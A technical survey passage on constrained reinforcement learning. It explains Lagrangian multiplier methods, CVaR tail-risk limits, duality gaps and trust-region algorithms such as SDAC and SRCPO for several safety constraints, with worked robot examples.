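Algorithms alternate between two steps. In the policy step, the multipliers stay fixed and the agent trains to increase $L$. For limits on mean cost, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$. In the multiplier step, the algorithm estimates each risk from recent runs and sets

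$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat\rho_k - d_k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. A multiplier rises while its constraint is broken and falls while there is room to spare. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a learned price.

### Two updates by hand

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 per parcel and has two CVaR limits at δ = 0.1, one of 100 units on charge and one of 0.1 on collisions. The collision limit allows 1% of runs to have one collision each. Both multipliers start at 0, and $\eta = 0.01$.

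| | Charge | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 100 | 0.1 |
| CVaR of the first policy | 120 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier after the first update | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| CVaR of the second policy | 90 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier after the second update | 0.1 | 0.004 |

After the first update, saving five units of charge counts as much as one parcel, so the robot drives in a way that uses less charge. Its collisions were at three times the limit, a much worse violation than the 20% excess in charge, but the collision multiplier is still too small to change how the robot drives. If the robot slows down near shelves only once that multiplier reaches 10, it needs 5,000 updates at this rate.

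Measuring charge in units ten times smaller makes both the cost and the excess ten times larger, so the penalty builds up a hundred times as fast. One remedy is to divide each cost by its limit. The excesses are then 0.2 and 2, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the first update sets the collision multiplier to 10 in the original units, but the charge multiplier to only 0.001, which may need many more updates to become large enough. Dividing by the limits makes the violations comparable, but the multiplier each constraint needs still depends on how much reward the agent gives up to meet it.

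*SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of robots, uses such budget-relative updates, with a separate critic, budget and multiplier for each local constraint. In its three-dimensional tasks, it caps these multipliers at 2. A cap stops penalties from growing without limit, but the agent will keep breaking any constraint that needs a larger multiplier.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* deals with runaway multipliers differently. When an agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a constraint, that multiplier can become so large that it destabilises training. The 2021 paper, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore converts the multipliers into shares that add up to 1 together with the weight on reward:

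$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With two constraints and all parameters at 0, the reward and each constraint have a one-third share. Raising $z_1$ to 3 increases the first constraint's share to 91% and reduces the other two shares to 4.5% each. The second constraint still has the same weight relative to the reward, but much less influence on each update.

Scale problems can also return when an algorithm normalises its training signal. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and standardises their scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that combining the reward and the multiplier-weighted costs before standardising changes how much each cost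 counts. The combined signal gives the separately standardised cost $k$ a weight of $\lambda_k\sigma_k/\sigma_S$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that cost and $\sigma_S$ that of the sum. A violation that occurs in 1% of outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.1, while one that occurs in half of them has 0.5. With equal multipliers, the rare violation therefore gets about a fifth of the weight of the common one.

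Girgis and colleagues standardise each signal separately and then apply the multipliers. This made training more stable in a grid world with lava and a draining battery, where the limit on each violation was 1%. They acknowledge that it does not preserve the original objective exactly. Within one group, the shared denominator $\sigma_S$ divides every term by the same number, so it cannot change the balance between the reward and the other constraints, although they say it does. It can change how much different groups count.

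### Why multipliers oscillate

A multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising until the cost is back at its limit. By then it may be too high, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary until the multiplier falls. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) compare this to a controller that reacts only to the accumulated error.

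The two routes from the first section illustrate the problem. The fast route earned 10 at a cost of 4, the slow route earned 6 at no cost, and the limit on mean cost was 1. The fast route is better when the multiplier is below 1, and the slow route is better when it is above 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.95, the robot takes the fast route, and the multiplier rises by 0.3 to 1.25. The robot then takes the slow route for three updates, each of which lowers the multiplier by 0.1, and the cycle repeats. Over the whole cycle the robot takes the fast route a quarter of the time, as the best policy would, but its policy at any point in training is to take only one of the two routes.

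Standard guarantees have the same weakness. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), they cover a policy chosen at random from all those produced in training, but practitioners usually deploy only the last one. In the example, the last policy either has a cost of four times the limit or earns 6 instead of 7.

A more exact multiplier step does not help. For a fixed policy, $L$ is linear in each multiplier, so its minimum lies at one end of the allowed range. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exact response therefore switches between zero and the maximum. Small steps make the multiplier swing gradually instead.

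Stooke and colleagues instead add two terms to the accumulated error, one for the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. If $e_k$ is the current excess over the limit, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I\sum e_k + K_P\,e_k + K_D\,\Delta e_k\Big).$$

The new terms damp the swings, but each needs a suitable gain. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the gain $K_D$ on two simulated driving tasks. On CarPush, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average cost from 35 to 121. On CarButton, the average cost was lowest (68) at a gain of 0.1 and highest (114) at a gain of 1. A gain that works well on one task may therefore work badly on another, and each constraint may need its own gain.

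The *augmented Lagrangian* adds a quadratic penalty, which makes the effective price of a cost

$$\max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \beta\,(\mathbb{E}[C_k] - d_k)\big).$$

This effective multiplier responds immediately to the current excess. In the two-route example with $\lambda = 1$, it is below 1 if the robot takes the fast route less than a quarter of the time and above 1 if more often, so the right mixture is now the only optimum. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy then converges. For small problems with a table of states, their bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64. On larger robot simulations, their method performed about as well as established ones. *CSPO* (2026) warns that in deep reinforcement learning the quadratic penalty can cause rapid multiplier growth and oscillation.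 The convergence proof also relies on expected costs being linear in visit counts, so it does not cover CVaR.

### A multiplier for the tail

The percentile-risk algorithm of Chow and colleagues, which they posted in 2015 and published in 2017, applies the Lagrangian method to a CVaR constraint. Their paper generalises results that two of them, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, had presented in 2014. The algorithm uses the formula for CVaR as a minimum over thresholds and treats the threshold $\nu$ as an auxiliary variable to learn along with the policy. With reward in place of their objective cost, the Lagrangian is

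$$L(\pi,\nu,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\Big(\nu + \tfrac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big] - d\Big).$$

In each iteration, the agent runs its current policy several times and makes three updates. The threshold $\nu$ rises if more than a fraction δ of the runs have a cost of at least $\nu$, and falls if fewer do. The policy update makes high-reward runs more likely and makes runs with costs above $\nu$ less likely, in proportion to how far their costs exceed it. The multiplier then changes by the estimated risk minus the limit.

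Suppose δ = 0.1, the limit is 12 and the threshold is 8. Of 20 runs, three have costs of 10, 12 and 14, and the rest have costs below 8. The threshold rises because 15% of the runs lie above it, which is more than 10%. With the threshold still at 8, the estimated risk is $8 + (2+4+6)/(20 \cdot 0.1) = 14$, although the worst 10% of runs average only 13. Because the threshold is too low, the estimate exceeds the limit by 2 instead of 1, and the multiplier rises twice as much as it should.

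The algorithm avoids such errors in the long run by using three learning speeds. The threshold changes fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Step sizes of $k^{-0.6}$, $k^{-0.8}$ and $k^{-1}$ at iteration $k$ would satisfy the paper's conditions. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so the variables can move any distance, and its squares have a finite sum, so the effect of noise fades. The ratio of each step size to the next faster one goes to zero. The proof can therefore treat the policy and multiplier as constant while the threshold settles, and treat the threshold as settled while the policy adapts.

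Chow and colleagues prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum, meaning that no feasible policy with similar parameters does better, though a very different policy might. They assume, among other things, that some policy stays strictly within the limit. The multiplier has an upper bound, which the algorithm doubles if the multiplier converges to it. The shrinking step sizes also make the method slow, and when δ is small, few runs provide information about the tail. At δ = 0.01, only about one run in a hundred contributes to the penalty, with a weight of 100.

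They also give versions that learn at every step instead of waiting for whole runs. These require the state to include the running cost and the critic to learn faster than the other three variables. The theorems cover one risk constraint. An extension to $K$ constraints would naturally have a threshold, a multiplier and a separate tail estimate for each constraint.

### When a mixture breaks the limit

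Computing a policy for given multipliers and then adjusting the multipliers solves the *dual problem*,

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

The dual problem's value is never below that of the constrained problem, and the difference is the *duality gap*. For the two routes, the inner maximum is the larger of $10 - 3\lambda$ and $6 + \lambda$. Its smallest value is 7, at $\lambda = 1$. The best mixture of the routes also has a reward of 7, so there is no gap.

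This works because mixing policies averages their expected rewards and costs. If the agent tosses a coin before each run to choose between two policies, its expected reward and costs are halfway between theirs, so a mixture of feasible policies is also feasible. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for any number of constraints on expected costs, provided some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The result holds approximately for neural networks that are flexible enough.

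For CVaR, the mixture argument fails, since a random choice can be riskier than either option, as Section 3 showed. Let δ = 0.5. Policy 1 always causes damage of 10. Policy 2 causes no damage with probability 0.75 and damage of 20 with probability 0.25. Both have a CVaR of 10. A fair coin flip between them gives 20 with probability 0.125, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The worst half of its outcomes averages

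$$\frac{0.125 \cdot 20 + 0.375 \cdot 10}{0.5} = 12.5,$$

so two policies that each meet a limit of 10 can form a mixture that breaks it.

A second constraint turns this into a duality gap. Suppose that Policy 1 earns 4 and uses 60 units of charge, Policy 2 earns 8 and uses 100, and the limit on mean charge is 80. The agent can use only these policies or mixtures of them. Policy 2 breaks the charge limit and every mixture of the two breaks the damage limit, so the agent has to use Policy 1, and the constrained optimum is 4. The dual value is 6, with a multiplier of 0.1 on charge, because the Lagrangian counts each policy's damage separately and neither exceeds the limit of 10. A gap remains even with a damage limit of 11. Policy 1 then meets both limits with room to spare, and the agent can use Policy 2 in at most 20% of runs. It therefore earns at most 4.8, but the dual value is still 6.

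During training with a damage limit of 10, the charge multiplier would oscillate around 0.1 and the agent would alternate between the two policies. Choosing at random among these past policies, as the standard guarantees require, gives an average charge of 80 and a damage CVaR of 12.5, which exceeds the limit even though each policy meets it on its own.

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, give a counterexample with a single constraint. In effect, the agent chooses between doing nothing and an action with a gain of 1 and a cost of 1, because all intermediate actions are worse than a mixture of these two. Under a CVaR limit $d$ below 1, it can take the action with probability at most $\delta d$, so its expected gain is also at most $\delta d$. The dual value is $d$, which leaves a duality gap of $(1-\delta)d$. At $\delta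 = 0.1$, the dual value is ten times the achievable gain, and at $\delta = 1$ the gap disappears.

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis also prove that the gap is zero for a large class of one-step decisions in which part of the randomness averages out before the risk measure applies. In a radio link, for example, fast fluctuations in signal strength average out within a message, and the risk measure applies to the slow fluctuations that remain.

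Two papers seem to disagree about a similar question, whether a duality gap can exist when constraints must hold in the worst of several possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case with a gap, while *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves that there is none. The 2024 proof closes the gap by defining the worst-case value of a mixture as the average of the separate worst cases, which changes what the limit on a mixture means. Applied to CVaR, the same definition would assign the coin flip a risk of 10 instead of 12.5.

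### Duality for fixed thresholds

In the example with a damage limit of 10, Policy 1 passes the CVaR test only at a threshold of 10 and Policy 2 only at a threshold of 0. Their mixture fails because no single threshold works for both. For any fixed threshold, however, the constraint is an ordinary limit on an expectation, so a mixture of policies that each satisfy it also satisfies it.

Lee and colleagues build their October 2025 method for optimized certainty equivalents on this fact. They keep the search over thresholds outside the dual problem:

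$$\max_{\nu}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; L(\pi,\nu,\lambda).$$

Here $\nu$ contains one threshold for each constraint and one for the objective. If the thresholds are fixed, the rewards are bounded and some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, the zero-gap theorem for expected values applies. To extend this result to the full problem, which also optimizes the thresholds, Lee and colleagues assume that such a policy exists for every choice of thresholds in some convex region around the best ones. The three-part problem restricted to that region then has the same value as the constrained problem. With neural networks, the error is proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can represent any policy.

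In the example with a damage limit of 11, this ordering gives the correct value of 4.8 instead of 6, but it leaves a hard search over thresholds. Policy 1 passes for thresholds from 9 to 11 and Policy 2 for thresholds from −1 to 2, but no mixture passes between 2 and 9. A gradual search that starts at 1 would have to cross this range to reach Policy 1. Lee and colleagues note that the right region is unknown in practice and that a reasonable initial guess improves the chances of finding it. They leave open whether the full dual problem in their setting also has no gap without their extra assumption.

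In that setting, the risk measure applies to per-step values, not episode totals (Section 2), so the theorem does not cover the episode limits of Chow and colleagues. Discounting has the same effect as stopping the run at step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ and recording only the value at that step. As δ approaches 0, the measure approaches the worst value that can occur at any step, however late. The same ordering could in principle apply to episode totals if the state included the running costs.

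The algorithm trains a policy almost to its optimum with a standard method, adjusts the thresholds and multipliers, and repeats. It converges to a nearly stationary point, which need not be the global optimum. In four navigation tasks with one CVaR constraint each, Lee and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no constraint:

| Task | Cost, unconstrained | Cost, CVaR limit | Return, unconstrained | Return, CVaR limit |
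|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Each zero is an average over only ten episodes. A policy that causes damage in one episode out of ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten episodes without any. The table also doesn't include an agent trained under a limit on the mean, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from CVaR. On Button, the constrained agent avoided all recorded costs but earned only about a tenth of the unconstrained agent's return.

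### When caution prevents learning

Even when a suitable multiplier exists, the agent may never find the policy it needs. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, July 2025) shows this with a maze that has two paths to the goal. The short path has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is present, while the long path always has a cost of 4. With a limit of 5 and δ = 0.05, only the long path is acceptable, because the short path has a CVaR of 20 when the guard appears in 10% or 15% of runs.

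An agent with a limit on mean cost took the short path, as expected. The risk-averse WCSAC algorithm from the previous section sometimes took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think the algorithm overestimates the cost of the long path early on and stops exploring that path, so it never collects the experience that would correct the estimate.

Their algorithm, *optimistic risk-averse actor-critic* (ORAC), trains several cost critics and uses the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. For exploration, it subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from the predicted cost and adds a similar bonus to the predicted reward. It then shifts the agent's actions in the direction that improves the optimistic reward minus the priced optimistic cost. The price at each step is

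$$\bar\lambda = \max\big(0,\; \lambda - (d - \hat Q_C)\big),$$

where $\hat Q_C$ is the optimistic estimate of the CVaR. With a multiplier of 3 and a limit of 5, an estimate of 4 gives a price of 2, and an estimate of 9 gives a price of 7. These prices affect only which actions the agent tries. The policy itself learns with the ordinary multiplier. The formula subtracts a cost from a price, so its effect changes with the units of the cost, much like the multiplier updates above.

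ORAC's main benefit over WCSAC is that more training runs succeed. With a guard probability of 15%, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. At 10%, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. McCarthy and colleagues also report that ORAC learned faster, averaging 230,000 steps against WCSAC's 308,000 at 15% and 263,000 against 425,000 at 10%, but these averages count each failed run as 500,000 steps. Among successful runs alone, WCSAC was faster at 15%, taking about 180,000 steps to ORAC's 230,000, and slower at 10%, taking about 250,000 to ORAC's 204,000.

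The results on larger tasks are less clear. CityLearn simulates a building whose temperature must stay comfortable despite power cuts.

| Task and limit | δ | Return, WCSAC | Return, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 0.5 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, 10 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, 10 | 0.5 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
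| PointButton1, 10 | 0.25 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, 720 | 0.05 | −1417.6 | −1299.3 | 699.7 | 702.8 |

On the navigation tasks, the differences in return are smaller than the spread between training runs, and neither algorithm met the limit on PointButton1 at δ = 0.25. The improvement on CityLearn is larger. The building's temperature violated its limit in 65% of the time steps during power cuts, compared with 70%. An agent with a limit on mean cost had a much better return there, −605.9, but its mean cost of 772.6 exceeded even that limit.

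ORAC does not guarantee safety while the agent explores. All of these tasks had a single cost constraint. With several constraints, overestimating any one cost could keep the agent from an acceptable path, and underestimating any one could lead it into danger.

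## Learning from all constraint gradients together

A multiplier method combines the reward and the weighted constraint penalties into one signal, and the weights can overshoot before they settle. Another family of algorithms keeps a separate gradient for the reward and for each constraint. At every update, it directly computes a small policy change that suits them all.

### Small steps and bad starts

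These algorithms usually rely on a *trust region*. The agent's data come from its current policy, so they predict the effect of a change well only if the new policy still acts much like the old one. The algorithm therefore limits the *KL divergence* between the two, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, averaged over states. For a small change $x$ in the policy's parameters, the divergence is about $\tfrac12 x^\top H x$, where the matrix $H$ describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. If $g_0$ is the gradient of the expected reward and $g_k$ the gradient of the $k$-th risk, each update solves

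$$\max_x\; g_0^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 x^\top H x \le \varepsilon, \qquad \rho_k(C_k) + g_k^\top x \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the region. *Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, makes this kind of update when the limits are on expected cost.

Sometimes the problem has no solution. For example, an untrained legged robot falls over almost at once, which breaks its limits on balance and height, and no policy within one small step can keep it upright. With a single constraint, CPO handles this by taking a recovery step that lowers the cost as fast as possible and ignores the reward. With several constraints, the simplest extension is to pick one broken constraint, lower its cost, and then pick again. In *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, Kim,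 Lee and Oh (2023) call this the naive approach.

It works less well when repairs conflict. Suppose the warehouse robot's policy has only two parameters, and each step has length at most 1. A step $(x_1, x_2)$ changes the collision risk by $x_1$ and the charge risk by $-0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Both risks are far above their limits. The best step is $(-1, 0)$ for reducing collision risk alone and $(0.6, -0.8)$ for reducing charge risk alone.

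| | Change in collision risk | Change in charge risk |
|---|---|---|
| One step for collisions | −1 | +0.6 |
| One step for charge | +0.6 | −1 |
| Both of these steps together | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Two steps in a shared direction | −0.89 | −0.89 |

The shared direction is $(-1, -2)$, shortened to length 1. A step in this direction makes less progress on each risk than a step aimed at that risk alone, but it doesn't undo progress on either, so the robot gets back within its limits in fewer than half as many steps.

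Some methods instead start from the step that is best for reward and correct it for one constraint after another. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) shows that the result depends on the order of the corrections whenever the constraints' gradients are correlated.

### One program for every constraint

The *safe distributional actor-critic* (SDAC) of Kim, Lee and Oh finds a shared direction by solving a quadratic program, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

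$$\min_x\; \tfrac12 x^\top H x \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k^\top x + c_k \le 0 \;\text{ for every } k,$$

$$c_k = \min\Big(\sqrt{2\varepsilon\, g_k^\top H^{-1} g_k},\;\; \rho_k(C_k) - d_k + \zeta\Big).$$

Here $c_k$ is the reduction that the program demands of risk $k$. Ordinarily this is the excess over the limit plus a safety margin $\zeta$. If the robot meets a limit with room to spare, $c_k$ is negative, and the risk may rise by that much. The program therefore repairs the broken constraints without breaking the others, at least as far as the linear approximation holds. If the solution is longer than the trust region allows, the algorithm keeps its direction and shortens it:

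$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \min\Big(1,\, \sqrt{2\varepsilon / (x^\top H x)}\Big)\, x.$$

The square root in $c_k$ is the largest reduction in risk $k$ that any step within the trust region could achieve. Without this cap, a risk far above its limit would almost entirely determine the step's direction. In the example, if the required reductions are 10 for collisions and 1 for charge, the uncapped step, once shortened to fit the trust region, lowers the collision risk by 0.75 and the charge risk by only 0.08. With the cap, both required reductions are 1 and both risks fall by 0.45.

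Kim, Lee and Oh say the cap makes the method independent of gradient scale. A change of units would mostly cancel out even without the cap, because it multiplies the gradient and the excess by the same factor. The cap mainly removes differences in how far away the limits are.

They also prove that repeating this step brings the policy within all its limits after finitely many updates. The theorem assumes that each risk is a convex and differentiable function of the policy's parameters, that its gradient does not change too abruptly, and that the eigenvalues of $H$ stay above some positive number. It also requires that some policy meet every limit by more than $\zeta$ and that the trust region be small enough. While a target is too far to reach in a single step, every update strictly lowers that risk. Once the target is within reach, the policy already meets the actual limit, because the margin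 $\zeta$ is at least as large as the remaining distance. A smaller margin therefore requires a smaller trust region.

Convexity is a strong assumption, since the risks of a neural-network policy are generally not convex in its weights. The assumption about the margin also fails in the experiments, which set $\zeta$ equal to the smallest limit. A policy that met this limit by more than $\zeta$ would need a negative risk, which is impossible when costs are non-negative. The theorem also does not cover speed. Kim, Lee and Oh compare worst-case times for the shared step and the naive approach in a small tabular problem, but they say they cannot formally show that the shared step is faster.

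### A risk formula borrowed from the normal distribution

SDAC measures each risk by the mean and standard deviation of the total cost:

$$\rho(C) = \mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\delta))}{\delta}\,\mathrm{Std}(C),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor is 0 at δ = 1, about 1.27 at δ = 0.25 and about 2.06 at δ = 0.05. For normally distributed costs, the formula gives exactly the CVaR.

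For other costs it is not coherent because, like the variance, it penalises unexpectedly low costs. At δ = 0.25, a policy that costs 10 in 95% of runs and nothing in the rest has a risk of 9.5 + 1.27 × 2.18 = 12.3, compared with 10 for Policy A, which always costs 10. With a limit of 11, SDAC would accept A and reject the better policy. Kim, Lee and Oh concede that such limits may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They considered a true CVaR constraint with a learned threshold, but two of them had found in earlier experiments that the extra variable can destabilise training.

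The policy update uses the critics' estimates of these quantities directly, so a systematic error in a critic can move the policy in the wrong direction. SDAC trains its critics on a weighted mixture of their own next-step predictions and data from complete runs, because the predictions pass on their errors and the data from complete runs are noisy. In a two-state test problem, the distance between the estimated and true distributions after 25 rounds was 2.8 with only next-step predictions, 0.9 with a mixture weighted towards longer stretches, and 1.1 with only complete runs.

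### Three constraints on legged robots

Kim, Lee and Oh tested the method on three simulated robots, the four-legged Mini-Cheetah and Laikago and the two-legged Cassie. Each robot had to follow commands for its forward speed and its rate of turning, for 500 steps. It had three costs:

| Concern | Cost at each step | Limit on the average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 if the body tilts by 15° or more | 0.025 |
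| Height | 1 if the centre of mass is too low | 0.025 |
| Foot timing | Share of feet that are up or down at the wrong time | 0.4 |

The limit on foot timing is loose because it is mainly meant to produce a regular gait. A robot that never lifts its feet has a cost of 0.5. If a robot fell, the simulation froze it in place until the end of the episode, so the costs of the fall kept adding up.

SDAC satisfied all constraints in a little over half as many steps as the second-best method (1.93 times fewer), averaged over the three robots with five training runs for each method. It also had the highest reward and the fewest violations on every robot. The competing trust-region methods, including CPO, met the limits reliably but took longer because they corrected violations of one constraint at a time. WCSAC, which relies on a multiplier, did not stay within the limits and had the lowest reward.

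The rival methods also had different critics, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the shared step. A further experiment isolated it by replacing only SDAC's repair rule with the naive one, which went through the constraints in a fixed order. With the naive rule, the robot took longer to meet the limits and trained less smoothly.

All the three-constraint tests used δ = 1, which reduces the risk formula to the mean. Kim, Lee and Oh chose this setting to concentrate on handling several constraints, but it means the tests cover several average limits rather than several tail limits. A mean limit of 0.025 is also fairly permissive about falls. A robot that never tilted in 95% of its runs but fell over halfway through the other 5% would have an average balance cost of 0.025.

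A separate test of risk aversion used four navigation tasks from Safety Gym with one constraint each. At δ = 0.25, SDAC met the limit on all four and had 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best method. Its returns were in the middle or upper part of the range. Because a single constraint creates no conflicting repairs to reconcile, this result provides evidence about the critics and the risk formula but little about the quadratic program.

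Another experiment compared SDAC with ordinary reinforcement learning that subtracts weighted costs from the reward. An automatic search tried 63 sets of weights on Mini-Cheetah and ranked them by task reward alone, so it did not select for safety. With the five highest-ranked sets, the agent struggled to get its height cost below the limit.

The quadratic program needs one gradient for each constraint and an inner product for each pair, so the computation grows with the square of the number of constraints. Three constraints require 9 inner products and thirty require 900, each between vectors with one entry per policy parameter. This hardly mattered on Mini-Cheetah, where SDAC trained for 8.4 hours, compared with 6.5 for a similar trust-region method, 16.4 for WCSAC and 2.0 for CPO. SDAC solves the quadratic program only while the policy is outside its limits.

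### Searching for the thresholds

A year later the same three researchers, with others, replaced the normal approximation with true spectral risk measures. The method of Kim, Cho and colleagues, *spectral-risk-constrained policy optimization* (SRCPO), uses the fact that a CVaR limit becomes an ordinary limit on an expectation once its threshold is fixed. To extend this to other spectral measures, it approximates the weights $\phi(u)$ by a staircase with $M$ steps of heights $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$. The expectation to limit is then that of

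$$g_\nu(C) = \eta_1 C + \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} (\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i)\,(C - \nu_i)^+,$$

apart from a term that does not depend on the policy. Each jump in the staircase needs one threshold, so a CVaR limit needs just one and a five-step staircase needs four.

Kim, Cho and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by $c_{\max}\,\phi(1)/((1-\gamma)M)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost of a step. The bound shrinks as $M$ grows, but it is loose for the values of $M$ they used. For the power-shaped weights from Section 2 at δ = 0.25, with $c_{\max} = 1$, γ = 0.99 and $M = 5$, the bound is 80, while the total cost cannot exceed 100. CVaR limits avoid this error because their weights already form a staircase.

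SRCPO then splits the task into two nested problems:

$$\max_{\nu}\;\; \max_{\pi}\; \Big\{\mathbb{E}[R] \;:\; \rho_{k,\nu_k}(C_k) \le d_k \text{ for every } k\Big\}.$$

The inner problem is to find the best policy for fixed thresholds, where $\rho_{k,\nu_k}$ is the risk of cost $k$ calculated with those thresholds. The outer problem is to find the thresholds that allow the highest reward. Poorly chosen thresholds can only overstate a risk, so they may reduce the reward but cannot make an unsafe policy appear to satisfy the constraints. Lee and colleagues later added the same outer problem to their method, although they adjust the thresholds gradually.

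For the inner problem, SRCPO follows the reward gradient, corrected for the constraints, when the policy meets all of them. When the policy violates some, SRCPO follows a weighted sum of the gradients of the violated constraints, with weights from a quadratic program like SDAC's. Kim, Cho and colleagues write this program without the constraints that the policy already meets, so an update that fixes the violated constraints could break one of the others.

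They prove that the policy converges to the optimum of the inner problem if the states and actions fit in a finite table, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate and some policy meets every limit with a margin. The proof holds for a wide range of weights, including putting all the weight on one broken constraint. It therefore gives no reason to prefer shared repairs to the naive approach, and the evidence for shared repairs comes from experiments.

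The outer problem is harder because its objective may have several peaks. As the damage example in Section 5 showed, a gradual search can get stuck between two workable thresholds. Trying every combination takes exponential time. With 20 candidate values for each threshold, three CVaR limits give 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and each requires training a separate policy. With four thresholds per limit, in ascending order, there are 8,855 possibilities for each limit and about 700 billion for all three. A designer cannot search the limits one at a time, because the best threshold for one cost depends on the policy, which must also satisfy the other limits.

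SRCPO maintains a probability distribution over thresholds, called the *sampler*. It scores each choice of thresholds by the reward of the corresponding policy minus a penalty for exceeding the limits, and shifts probability towards higher-scoring choices. Suppose two choices have scores of 4.8 and 4.0 and are equally likely at first. With a step size of 0.1, the better one has a probability of 69% after 10 updates and 98% after 50. Kim, Cho and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the sampler ends up choosing only optimal thresholds if the list of candidates is finite. Together, the two theorems gave what they believed was the first guarantee of a global optimum for this kind of problem.

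The version of the algorithm that the theorems cover still requires exponential computation, because it updates a separate policy for every combination of thresholds in every round. The practical version avoids this by training one neural network that takes the thresholds as inputs, and only on combinations that the sampler draws. The sampler uses a truncated normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.05, so it explores only a small neighbourhood at any time. Random draws from the whole range could correct this, but they were switched off in the experiments to save tuning.

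### Several tail limits in practice

Kim, Cho and colleagues tested SRCPO on a two-legged and a four-legged robot, with the same three costs as before and CVaR limits at δ = 0.25. They trained each method five times. SRCPO earned the highest reward among the methods whose costs stayed below the limits, ahead of SDAC with its normal approximation and two methods that learn CVaR thresholds. The same held on four navigation tasks with one constraint.

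These tests involve several tail limits at once, but the published costs are averages per step, and an average below the limit does not show that a policy meets a CVaR limit. *BCPPO* (2026) trained 175 policies with seven methods on five tasks, and 18 of those policies kept their mean cost within the budget while their CVaR exceeded it.

SRCPO's theorems also assume that the policy sees the augmented state, which includes a record of past cost. In the experiments, the policy and critic networks saw only the original state, to keep the comparison with other methods fair. Kim, Cho and colleagues suggest that SRCPO performed best because only it guarantees an optimum, but that guarantee does not apply to the agents they tested, which used neural networks and had no record of past cost.

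They also examined the full distribution of costs over 500 episodes on one navigation task. Among policies with a similar average cost, those trained with CVaR had a wider gap between the 50th and 99th percentiles than those trained with weights that kept rising towards the worst outcomes. This is expected, because CVaR weights all outcomes in the tail equally. The task had a single constraint, so it is unclear whether the choice of weights matters as much when several constraints compete.

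### What happens with six constraints

In October 2026, Lim and Yoo tested SDAC's policy update again on Cassie and Laikago, this time with tail-weighted limits at δ = 0.05 and 0.25 on all three costs. SDAC and their own method, LOCU, met all the limits and had the best returns. These results are the most direct support so far for shared repairs under several tail limits, with a caveat about how the experiments measured risk.

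SDAC's original code pools the predicted costs of many states and takes one standard deviation over all of them. Lim and Yoo found that this sometimes prevented training from converging, so they calculated the risk at each state and averaged the results. If half the states certainly lead to a cost of 0 and the other half to a cost of 10, the pooled standard deviation is 5, but the standard deviation at each state is 0, so their average is also 0. Averaging by state is more stable, but it resembles WCSAC's risk at each state, which can understate the risk of a whole episode.

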